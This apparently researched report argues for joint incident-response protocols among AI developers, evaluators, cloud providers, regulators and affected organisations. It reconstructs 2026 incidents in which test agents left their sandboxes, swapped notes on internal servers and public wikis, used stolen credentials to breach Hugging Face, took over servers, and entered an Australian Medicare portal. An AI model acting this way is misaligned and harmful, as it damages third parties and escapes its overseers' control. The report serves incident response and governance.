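# Joint written protocols for AI incident response among developers, regulators and affected organisations

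## What a joint incident protocol is and who needs one

A joint incident protocol is a procedure that several independent organisations draft and agree on together before an incident. It sets out who tells whom, who may order a given step, which records each party keeps and what the parties publish afterwards. Emergency services have used such procedures for decades. In artificial intelligence the proposal is recent, and it concerns incidents that affect others besides the developer, the company that trains the model.

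Most of these incidents involve agents, which are AI models with tools that let them act on other computers over many steps with little supervision. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security vendor Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October. About half reached an outside party. Mitiga has a commercial interest in the problem, and the count depends on what the developers chose to disclose, but even a much lower share would mean that many organisations had to deal with the effects of another company's AI test.

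Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, argues that in two OpenAI incidents that year, the responsible organisations failed to coordinate, as did the agents. Simon works in security at Microsoft and previously studied how people communicate in disasters. He proposes that AI labs, cloud providers and regulators build a procedure by consensus, with a common definition of a reportable incident, a preserved record of evidence and agreed terms for independent access to that record. His precedents come from earthquake exercises and cyberattacks on states, so his case for using such a procedure in AI rests on analogy.

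A joint procedure is more practical for these incidents than against ordinary hackers. US agencies now use the term "control incident" for cases where agents take significant uninstructed actions that breach their operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of such an incident, whereas in a cyberattack a computer system is the target. The other party is therefore a lawful company that can be contacted, can stop the agents and normally wants to, although the victim does not know whom to call.

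### An invented example

In an invented case, a developer in California has given a new model to an outside evaluator, a firm that tests models for dangerous abilities. The evaluator runs the test on computers rented from a cloud provider. At 02:00 UTC on a Saturday, which is still Friday evening in California, the agents under test enter the network of an Irish company that supplies hospitals. The supplier notices stolen credentials at 09:00 and the developer's monitor flags the test at 11:00, but neither company knows of the other.

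The supplier's staff will probably assume a human criminal is responsible and start looking for one. The developer's engineers have a test that has gone outside its limits, and they must first find out whether the alarm is real. Both reactions are sensible, but nine hours after the agents got in, nobody has connected the two problems.

This case involves seven parties: the developer, the evaluator, the cloud provider, the hospital supplier, California's emergency office, the EU AI Office (the European Commission's body for overseeing general-purpose AI models) and Ireland's cyber authority. Even if all seven had competent staff and good intentions, they could still lose most of the weekend.

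### How a joint protocol differs from plans, laws, agreements and guidance

Several existing documents look as if they already cover the Irish case. The most useful tool for sorting them comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an issue brief of May 2026, separates three activities that people often run together:

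- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. It flows in several directions and depends on trust.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority after an event that meets set criteria. It normally flows one way, from company to authority, and usually because a law or order requires it.
- Incident response is the work of containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering, in real time and with incomplete facts.

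The Forum separates the three for practical reasons. A company will share less if joining a sharing forum exposes it to reporting duties, and reports to a government won't help contain an incident if the government employs nobody who can act on them. The Forum's members are among the companies that would carry the reporting duties, so its warnings against broad definitions and short deadlines deserve some caution, but the three-way distinction is sound despite that interest.

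A joint protocol is part of incident response, though it also includes notices and exchanges of information. In the Forum's brief, the developer's own technical, legal and security teams lead the response, and outsiders such as forensic consultants or government agencies join depending on the nature and severity of the event. The comparison table lists "affected parties" among the actors, but the brief gives them no task. A joint protocol would go further by specifying in advance who joins and what each participant does.

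An internal response plan is the related document most easily mistaken for a joint protocol, because their contents look similar. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, contains playbooks and a matrix of responsibilities for a security operations centre. Saul (2026), who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, tells organisations to list their non-human identities (the accounts and keys that software uses), map their data flows, document how their systems fail and draw up a decision tree for containment. Each organisation does this work on its own systems, and the resulting plan binds nobody else.

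Developers' plans have had the same limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a version of Anthropic's safety policy that promised procedures for pausing training, for a security breach involving model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and for severe failures of its safeguards. The policy also promised exercises, but it did not mention sharing information with outside parties during an incident. Anthropic could have followed such a plan fully without telling the Irish supplier anything. A joint protocol still depends on good internal plans, because a developer that cannot halt its own agents quickly can promise little to others.

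Reporting laws are binding even if the parties have never met, but a report goes from a company to an authority. The developer can file one in California and the hospital supplier another in Dublin, both complete and on time, while the agents are still in the network. Reporting rules may also assume a simpler incident than the one that happens. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised the European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents under Article 73 of the EU AI Act for assuming that one system causes an incident and one actor is responsible for it. The paper's examples involve several AI systems reacting to each other. The Irish case involves only one developer's agents, but the model, the test, the machines and the damage each involve a different company.

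The Frontier Model Forum has the best-known information-sharing agreement in the field. Its member firms signed it in March 2025, and the first participants were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Members may use what they receive for incident response, but only to strengthen their response plans in advance. The Forum says that sharing under the agreement has already led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it gives no details that would let outsiders check this. The agreement does not include affected organisations such as a hospital supplier, and it is not meant for handling an intrusion as it happens.

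The newest of these documents is voluntary guidance. Three US agencies issued it in October 2026: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian networks, the standards body NIST (National Institute of Standards and Technology), and the National Security Agency (NSA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* sets out ten practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Some of the practices cover coordinating with affected parties and notifying government, but the main audience is organisations that train or evaluate such agents. The TechRadar piece fairly objects that none of the outside organisations hit in 2026 was doing either at the time. Guidance for developers could still help victims indirectly if developers followed it, but it cannot commit a particular evaluator and a particular cloud provider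 to answer each other's calls.

Signing a shared accord does not create a joint protocol. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have all signed a voluntary accord with the White House. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the milestones they agreed in December 2026 concern internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. These may prevent some incidents, but they do not cover what one company does when an incident is already affecting another organisation's systems.

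Governments have sometimes doubted that a detailed procedure is possible. CISA's (2024) draft US national cyber incident plan describes itself as "not a step-by-step instruction manual" and says it could not be one because every incident is different. The plan divides the work into four lines of effort: helping to protect systems, pursuing the attacker, supplying intelligence, and the affected organisation's own response. The differences between incidents make it hard to specify technical steps in advance, because those depend on what the agents have done. They are much less of an obstacle to agreeing on contact details, the authority to halt a test or a duty to save logs, all of which the parties can settle before an incident.

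### Who holds what

The case for a *joint* procedure depends on the claim that no single party has both the knowledge and the power to end the incident. The table shows how these are typically divided. The division varies by incident, particularly between developer and evaluator, since either may run the agents.

| Party | What it is best placed to know | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves; alerts from its own monitoring | Halt the agents, withdraw access to the model, return to an earlier version |
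| Outside evaluator | The task, the instructions and the intended limits of the test | Stop the test and save its environment |
| Cloud provider | Which customer rents the machines; their network connections | Isolate machines or cut their connections |
| Software supplier | How its product works and who else uses it | Repair a flaw, withdraw a package, warn other users |
| Affected organisation | Its own access logs; which systems and data matter most | Cancel stolen credentials, isolate systems, keep essential services going |
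| Regulator | Reports from other companies | Require information and use its legal powers |
| Security agency | Threat intelligence, some of it secret | Warn other possible victims and support the technical response |

Evidence is split the same way. The TechRadar piece notes that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor keeps the record of the agent's steps, and the affected organisation keeps the audit logs of the accounts and systems the agent touched. In the Irish case, the supplier can see that a stolen credential opened a file server at a certain minute, but only the evaluator or the developer can see which agent did it and why. An investigator with both records could probably match them within an hour.

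Responsibility for containment is also divided. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda from RAND and the security firm Irregular, lists different actions for different roles: AI providers may need to revoke access or restrict what agents can do, organisations that run AI systems may need to disable affected applications, and organisations under attack need guidance on detection and attribution. The paper calls current practice "fragmented and sometimes improvised". Irregular sells AI security services, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop said that isolating one machine may not stop an agent, because it can reach several tools and connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The agents keep running on the rented cloud if the Irish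 supplier disconnects a server, and the stolen credentials still work if the evaluator stops the test.

Contracts could close part of this gap. The same workshop identified a need for stronger terms on incident notices and vendors' responsibilities, and such terms would suit the developer, the evaluator and the cloud provider, who already do business with each other. The hospital supplier has no contract with any of them, never bought the model and may never have heard of the evaluator. A developer cannot sign an agreement with every company that its agents might reach, so a workable protocol must also let companies without a contract take part, most plausibly through an authority that they would call anyway.

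*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) distinguishes finders, who discover a problem, from defenders, who act on it, and places a coordinator between them. Finders include developers' own evaluation teams, hired testers, independent researchers and government partners. The EU AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute would act as coordinators in their jurisdictions. The paper proposes a voluntary pilot and acknowledges that the US bodies it would involve have no mandate to require incident reports. In the Irish case, there are two finders by 11:00 but no coordinator.

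A developer needs a joint protocol when another organisation holds evidence or control necessary for responding to an incident. An internal plan is enough if agents misbehave inside a sealed test environment where the developer can see and stop everything. Official work has not yet met the need for joint protocols. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed clarifying coordination and responsibilities across developers, deployers and users as future work.

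### The stages of a response

Security teams usually work from an incident lifecycle written for one organisation. The traditional version, listed in a NIST workshop programme (2026), has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. *From Crisis to Control* (Neilon, 2024) describes a similar four-stage scheme for AI companies. When several organisations respond together, the hand-overs between them need their own stages, so it helps to divide the response into seven: detect, contain, notify, preserve, investigate, publish and resume.

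Detection happens twice in the Irish case, at 09:00 and at 11:00, and neither alarm reveals the whole incident. Containment then requires at least two parties, because the supplier must cancel the credentials and somebody on the American side must stop the agents. Notification lets the two sides coordinate. The sender of the first notice need only say that something may be wrong, when it began and whom to call back. If each side waits to notify the other until it understands the incident, it will wait a long time, because the other side has the facts it is missing.

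Preserving evidence starts at the same time as containment, because wiping a compromised machine or shutting down a test can destroy it. The loss is worse with AI because the parties cannot count on reproducing the incident, since a model may behave differently when an investigator repeats the same conditions. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the October practices call for operators to keep the model weights and the training, evaluation and deployment environments as far as an investigation needs them. Investigators then combine the parties' records into one account of what the agents did and how they got out.

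The stages overlap, and a fast-moving incident may not follow them in order. Participants in the NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. A protocol that requires many approvals before anyone can stop a test would be worse than having no protocol.

Publication means telling the public what happened, which the October practices recommend doing as early as feasible where appropriate. Hospitals that buy from the Irish company would want to know sooner than the general public, and would want different information. The last stage is the decision to resume. The practices recommend that operators first confirm that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work. This covers the developer and the evaluator, but the supplier has to decide separately when to reconnect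 its systems, and it can hardly do so safely until the other two tell it that the agents are gone.

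## What the organisations knew and whom they told in the 2026 incidents

Something close to the invented Irish case happened in July 2026. For several days, OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated an intrusion from opposite ends and exchanged messages without realising they were investigating the same one. Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, which lists events to the minute.

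OpenAI is therefore the main source of information about its own mistakes. METR and Redwood Research (2026), two research groups that OpenAI invited to study the agents' behaviour, covered only 26 June to 13 July, so they did not check what OpenAI's staff saw in May or how OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection. Hugging Face's account agrees with OpenAI's on when the intrusion took place. Much of OpenAI's report is also unflattering to OpenAI, which makes those parts easier to believe.

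### Six weeks of warnings inside OpenAI

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a closed environment without direct internet access. It left out some of the safeguards used in its public models to measure the models' full ability. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks caused most of the trouble, and some of them got out of the test environment and onto the internet.

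The first warning came earlier, during training. In May, agents working on separate tasks began leaving notes for each other on an internal server, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet against OpenAI's restrictions. Around that date, an internal team saw some of the forbidden internet access and an agent using the notes. Also on 26 May, agents used Hugging Face users' access tokens, which anyone could find online, to create material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, but it happened more than six weeks before Hugging Face noticed an attack. If the internal team saw the misuse of Hugging Face accounts, it already had a reason to contact the company in May.

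On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents had taken administrator control of the internal server the day before the alarm, but responders discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents' activity had overloaded the server and taken it offline.

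The response on 5 July was much stronger. OpenAI took the server offline, kept its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. On 6 July it told JFrog, the company that makes the server's software, about the flaw the agents had used. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. A few minutes after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents had found another way out and were on the internet again.

The notice to JFrog shows that OpenAI could inform an outside company within a day of finding a problem. Software companies have an established routine for telling a manufacturer about a flaw in its product, but they had no comparable routine for warning other companies that agents in a test had got onto the internet and might reach their systems.

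Whether OpenAI "knew" in May depends on whose knowledge counts. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* treats the May sighting as the company's knowledge, which is fair for judging its responsibility. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of the July response did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Both accounts can be true, because one team had seen the forbidden internet access, the June responders had seen the message board, and the people who approved the restart did not have all of this information.

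OpenAI's technical report concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's blog post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says "should have" instead, and adds that weaknesses in how the company escalated early signs of trouble contributed to the incident. The blog post concedes more because it accepts that staff had enough information to act on. OpenAI has since started to rewrite its escalation rules.

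OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company improved its monitors after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well they would catch a different one.

The internal failures before the breach may have been more extensive. *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (YAC News, 2026) reports that California has sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before July. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit.

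### Two investigations of the same intrusion

Agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to their test, and on 10 July one of them found 14 working credentials of Hugging Face users in public data. The agents entered the company's production systems on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July, about two and a half days later, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

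When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it knew a good deal about the attack but very little about its source. The company announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, that it had removed them and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents used, but named two possibilities: a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. It did not mention that the agents might have come from a developer's own test. Like the staff of the Irish supplier, Hugging Face's responders assumed that somebody had attacked them on purpose.

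When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI later accepted Hugging Face into a programme that gives trusted security teams fuller access to its models. Agreeing on such access beforehand would have helped Hugging Face even before anyone had identified the agents.

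OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Nobody at OpenAI yet suspected its own agents. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists this contact under 16 July, based on a conference talk by OpenAI staff, but the later technical report gives 17 July.

Those agents were still running and had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. A security alert went off at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster, a large group of linked machines. At first nobody connected the alert with Hugging Face's announcement three days earlier.

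The link emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials during their cleanup. The credentials were in files that the agents had stored with another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The responders contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two, because its own investigation had shown that the attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same Organization 1 account in its own records.

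OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it was responsible, and acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity before the two teams connected. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the two public statements came five days apart. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, stresses instead that OpenAI took a week after the breach to learn that its agents were responsible.

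Other organisations waited longer for the facts. By 28 July OpenAI had identified four accounts on four outside services that the agents had used during the Hugging Face incident, and it was still notifying the owners of affected services. The company reported that it had shut down all work on the experimental model's family by 23 July, but it then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

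### The Medicare portal in Australia

Services Australia did not know that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal it runs for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicine and turned to the portal after failing to get non-public data from a health agency. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

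The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to 10 September, 84 days later, but the first is a US date and the second an Australian one. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a reconstruction from emails and texts released to the Australian parliament on 23 November, uses Australian time throughout, which makes the gap 83 days.

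For up to 54 of those 83 days, OpenAI failed to detect what its agent had done. After the Hugging Face breach, its security team reviewed past agent activity and had recorded the incident by 12 August. For at least the last 29 days, OpenAI knew about the incident but failed to tell the Australian government.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the second delay happened because the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

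The 29 days are harder to excuse than the four days in July. Hugging Face had closed the holes in its own systems before anyone at OpenAI understood the incident. The Medicare portal had a flaw that let an outsider run commands on its server without an account or password. Only OpenAI knew about the flaw, which it could not fix, and the portal stayed online while OpenAI gathered facts. Nothing made public so far suggests that anyone else used the flaw.

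The delay continued for more than five and a half days after OpenAI sent the notice. At 2.42am on 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. It described a vulnerability, said an OpenAI model had found it, and offered a briefing and evidence. Staff read the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency) that afternoon and took the portal offline at 6pm.

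The agency seems to deserve little blame for this, since a public inbox receives many tips of mixed quality and Services Australia rated the incident as low in impact. But with an agreed contact, OpenAI could have reached the agency's 24-hour security operations centre.

News also spread slowly within the Australian government. The Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's local team on 16 September, and the next day it helped arrange a call with the company's security staff in San Francisco for five days later. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute all heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. That day an adviser to the responsible minister asked whether the agency had involved the institute. It had not, because its security team had been focused on fixing and checking the portal. The adviser suggested briefing the institute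 soon, since "we will get asked when they were advised".

Officials also worried about publication. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff noticed that OpenAI was disclosing other incidents and asked whether it would disclose this one next. The head of cybersecurity at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to promise not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The two sides were therefore starting to negotiate publication more than a week after the notice, while the agency was still searching its logs for anything else the agent had done. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September.

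### Wiki pages and misconfigured tests

The remaining incidents are less well documented, and for most of them the dates of the private messages are not public. They are still relevant because they involve different combinations of parties.

OpenAI's agents also used public websites as message boards. After one case on a German wiki came to light, Reuters reported ten more sites, including a chemistry teacher's site and the personal pages of Polish technology workers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. The agents had posted on these sites in ways that resembled spam, but had not hacked them. Six independent investigators, not OpenAI, gave Reuters the evidence. OpenAI told ITPro that it was reviewing serious effects on third parties first, that the field lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour, and that it was developing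 a disclosure framework.

Putting the serious cases first is reasonable, but it left the people least able to investigate low on the list. A teacher who finds strange text on a wiki will probably delete it, along with some of the evidence.

Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* explains that Meta, Google and Anthropic traced their incidents to misconfigured test environments that had been left connected to the internet. Meta's case is the closest to the Irish example. Irregular, the security firm that co-wrote the RAND research agenda, accidentally gave a Meta model internet access while testing it. The model exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. Meta confirmed the incident in August, after the news site The Information reported it.

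In the Meta incident, the evaluator, Irregular, made the error, and Meta's model altered something at a third company. Meta has not named that company or explained what the model altered, so outsiders cannot tell who noticed the change first, or whether the company learned of it from Meta, from Irregular or through its own alarms. Those facts would be the most useful ones for designing a protocol that includes evaluators.

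Google's case has the weakest public record of the three. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, an article on the Ukrainian local news site bzh.life, dates the case to May 2026 and reports that a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The article is a lead to follow up and does not establish when Google told the companies.

A developer can miss an incident even when it is actively looking for one. Anthropic searched 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents, which it disclosed in the summer. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a fourth incident, from a test in January. Staff found the missing transcripts in August, about seven months after the test, while assembling material to share with METR. This is only one case, but it suggests that agreements to share evidence can improve a company's knowledge of its own tests.

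In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported that agents using the two companies' models had taken unauthorised actions in security evaluations. More cases emerged in the autumn. In September OpenAI notified dozens of organisations, including the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the Census Bureau and the Department of Education. Agents had tried to get around protections on some websites. OpenAI maintains that the government data they reached in these cases was public, according to Gândul's *Agenții AI ai OpenAI au scăpat de sub control*, which relays BBC reporting. The company left each organisation to decide whether to publish. By the October hearing in Sydney, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was reviewing tests as far back as November 2025.

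### Delays inside organisations and between them

The table separates delays within one organisation from delays in passing information to another. It lists the 29 days in the Medicare case as a delay between organisations because OpenAI already had the information Services Australia needed, although a decision inside OpenAI caused the delay.

| Incident | Delay inside an organisation | Delay between organisations |
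|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | About 46 days from OpenAI's first sighting to the entry into Hugging Face; 8 more until OpenAI's alert of 19 July | 4 days from Hugging Face's announcement to the matching credentials; 7 days from the end of the breach |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days before OpenAI noticed; more than 5 days between the email's arrival at Services Australia and the portal's shutdown | At least 29 days from OpenAI's internal record to its email; the AI Safety Institute heard 9 days after the email |
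| Public wikis | Unclear | Unclear; outside investigators supplied evidence about ten sites |
| Anthropic's January test | About 7 months | Unclear |
| Meta's test at Irregular | Unclear | Unclear |
| Google's May test | Unclear | Unclear |

In the Hugging Face case, 55 days passed between the first sighting and the match. Only the last four, or about 7 per cent, came after Hugging Face's public announcement. The share rises to 13 per cent if the count starts when Hugging Face cut off the agents. In the Medicare case, at least 35 per cent of the 83 days passed after OpenAI knew. These figures do not measure harm, but they count against the view that the Hugging Face breach was mainly a failure of coordination between companies. OpenAI had the best chances to prevent the breach and could have acted on them without contacting anyone else.

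If OpenAI had promised under a joint protocol to report any forbidden internet access to an outside coordinator, the team in May might have needed a manager's attention to send the report, and the July leaders might then have known about the access. However, the staff on call in June correctly identified the activity and still judged that the test could continue, so they might also have seen no need to warn anyone. A duty to notify would have helped only if it applied regardless of the staff's judgement.

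Such a duty could also produce too many messages to read promptly. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by late September. Many of those may prove trivial. If each one required a call to another organisation, a message like the one about Medicare could easily sit unread for longer than 36 hours.

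The case for a joint protocol is strongest for the days after Hugging Face detected the agents. The two companies were in contact on 17 July, and together they had, or would soon have, the evidence that established the link on 20 July. OpenAI's report does not establish whether Hugging Face had already noticed the name of OpenAI's server in its records. If it had, a routine exchange of server names, accounts and stolen credentials could have revealed the link on 17 July. A private notice to the major developers on 13 July might have revealed it even sooner.

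OpenAI would probably have gained more from this than Hugging Face. The agents were already out of Hugging Face's systems, though the company would have known whom it was dealing with and could have asked for OpenAI's records. At OpenAI, the agents were still running on 17 July and did not gain administrator access to the research cluster until two days later.

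## Why organisations that intend to cooperate fail to coordinate

OpenAI's message to Hugging Face on 17 July 2026 did not connect the two companies' investigations because they had no way to find out that they were working on the same problem. Reluctance to confess cannot explain the failure, since nobody at OpenAI suspected the company's own agents that day.

People who study organisations distinguish a failure to coordinate from a lack of will. Organizations and Markets' *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (2010), a post on an academic blog, argues that economists have written far more about motivation than about coordination, although highly motivated people often fail badly at organising themselves. The two failures need different remedies. Fines, liability and publicity may change what a company wants to do, while a joint protocol mostly helps companies that already want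 to act together. A better contact list, for example, would do little to prevent a delay caused by someone who preferred to keep quiet.

### Dividing the work and neglecting to join it

Heath and Staudenmayer (2000) argue in *Coordination neglect* that people's everyday theories about how to organise lead them to neglect coordination. A group with a large task has to divide it and then combine the parts, but people focus mostly on dividing it. They also tend to strengthen a single component, such as a specialist team, when the problem is how the components fit together. When they do try to combine the parts, they rely on talking to each other, which often goes badly because people who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. Specialists have the most trouble because they must also translate for people outside their field.

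The paper is theoretical and draws on earlier research. It makes the mechanism believable but doesn't measure how often this kind of neglect causes a failure, and it covers work within organisations, not between them.

Still, it fits parts of the 2026 record, such as the May and June warnings that nobody at OpenAI connected before the July restart. The email about the Medicare portal may be an example of knowing too much, since OpenAI's security team had weeks of context when it wrote and the staff who checked Services Australia's public inbox had none.

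A written procedure can make someone responsible for coordination. It could name one person at each company whose only duty during an incident is to exchange server names, account names and stolen credentials with the other company, though it cannot make that person good at explaining a test environment to a hospital supplier. The drafters are also as prone as anyone else to list who does what, feel that the job is finished and leave out the hand-overs.

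### Accountability, predictability and common understanding

Okhuysen and Bechky (2009) reviewed research on coordination in organisations and concluded that routines, meetings, plans and schedules help people work together by creating three conditions. Accountability means it is clear who answers for each part of the work. Predictability means people can anticipate what others will do and when. Common understanding means they share a picture of the whole task and how their own part fits into it.

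Accountability, predictability and common understanding were all weak between OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face didn't know who was responsible for the agents in its systems, so it had no one to call. OpenAI's responders could not predict which stolen credentials Hugging Face would already have cancelled. Common understanding was the weakest, because at first neither company knew that OpenAI's test had caused the intrusion.

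Written rules probably help most with accountability, because a document can assign a task to a role. They help with predictability if people follow them often enough for others to expect it. Common understanding is much harder to write down in advance, because it concerns facts that nobody knows yet.

Later fieldwork gives further reasons not to expect too much of written protocols. Bechky and Chung (2017) observed people at work in equipment manufacturing and on film sets to compare how they coordinated. They build on the 2009 review's point that people have to coordinate the work whatever the organisation's formal design. Jarzabkowski et al. go further, describing coordinating mechanisms as social practices that people keep rebuilding as conditions change. If that is right, practice starts to diverge from a protocol soon after the parties sign it. However, a cloud provider and a hospital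 supplier that first speak during an incident don't have the weeks a film crew has to work out a new routine, so they will rely more heavily on the document because they have nothing else.

### Teams that turn inwards

Psychologists use the term "multiteam system" for a set of teams that must combine their expertise to reach goals that none can reach alone. CREST's *Bridging the Principle-Implementation Gap*, a report based on interviews about organisational change in the UK emergency services, applies the term to police, fire and ambulance crews. It notes that joint working between them is hard and often fails.

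Some of the qualities that make a team good can make it a poor partner to other teams. A close team has its own vocabulary and control room, and its members trust each other's judgement. Under pressure, they talk to the people they trust. Each team may then perform well by its own standards without passing on facts that another team needs.

*Decision inertia* (2015), by Alison, Power and colleagues, examined this problem in a simulated multi-agency disaster response. Agencies talked less to each other and more internally when a decision had no deadline, when it involved several agencies and when they lacked an overarching goal. Participants kept looking for information they did not need, and decisions stalled.

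The researchers call the result decision inertia, which means failing to act while struggling to choose between options that all look bad. A fire commander may have to choose between sending crews towards a possible gunman and leaving injured people without help. Waiting for one more report feels responsible, but while it lasts it has the same effect as choosing to leave the injured without help.

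This was a single exercise. It showed which conditions accompanied poor communication, but it did not compare groups that had deadlines with otherwise identical groups that had none. The finding still suggests some simple provisions for a protocol. The parties could set a time limit for each shared decision and agree on a default if nobody decides. For example, a test could stop unless the developer and the evaluator confirm within 30 minutes that it is inside its limits. The parties could also state the common goal in one sentence at the top. A written protocol cannot remove the fear of being blamed for a wrong call, which makes waiting attractive.

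OpenAI's 29-day delay over the Medicare portal has the features that Alison and Power's team describe. No deadline applied, two organisations were involved, and their immediate goals differed. OpenAI wanted to finish establishing the facts, while Services Australia would have wanted the portal safe. But an outsider could not tell whether OpenAI was stuck or stalling, and its explanation to the Australian inquiry is compatible with both.

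### Thirty-two emergencies and a shared doctrine

The UK emergency services have a long record of these failures. Pollock (2013) reviewed 32 major incidents from 1986 onwards and found recurring problems, including poor planning, inadequate training, ineffective communication, weak leadership and a failure to act on earlier recommendations. *The psychology of interoperability*, a systematic review of research on joint working between these services, quotes his definition of interoperability, which concerns how far organisations are able to cooperate coherently "as a matter of course". This is a demanding standard because it requires joint working to be routine rather than a skill used only in disasters.

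Pollock's evidence comes from incidents serious enough to produce official reports, so it cannot show how often joint responses go well. It is better evidence that organisations fail to learn from these incidents. A literature review from the Emergency Planning College, commissioned by the UK Cabinet Office, examined dozens of documents to find out why responders continually fail to learn the lessons they identify. It treats this as a problem everywhere, not just in Britain.

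Ministers and officials had already accepted that the emergency services were working together badly, and in 2012 they set up the Joint Emergency Services Interoperability Programme (JESIP). It produced a shared doctrine with five principles, under which police, fire and ambulance commanders should set up in the same place, communicate in plain language, coordinate their work, agree on what the risks are and share the same understanding of the situation.

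Two tools support the principles. METHANE is a fixed format for the first report from the scene, and its letters stand for:

- Major incident: whether anyone has declared one
- Exact location
- Type of incident
- Hazards, present or suspected
- Access: the safe routes in and out
- Number of casualties, and how badly hurt they are
- Emergency services: which are there and which the incident needs

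The joint decision model is a cycle that commanders go through together. They gather information, assess the risks and settle on a working strategy, consider their powers and procedures, identify options, then act and review what happened.

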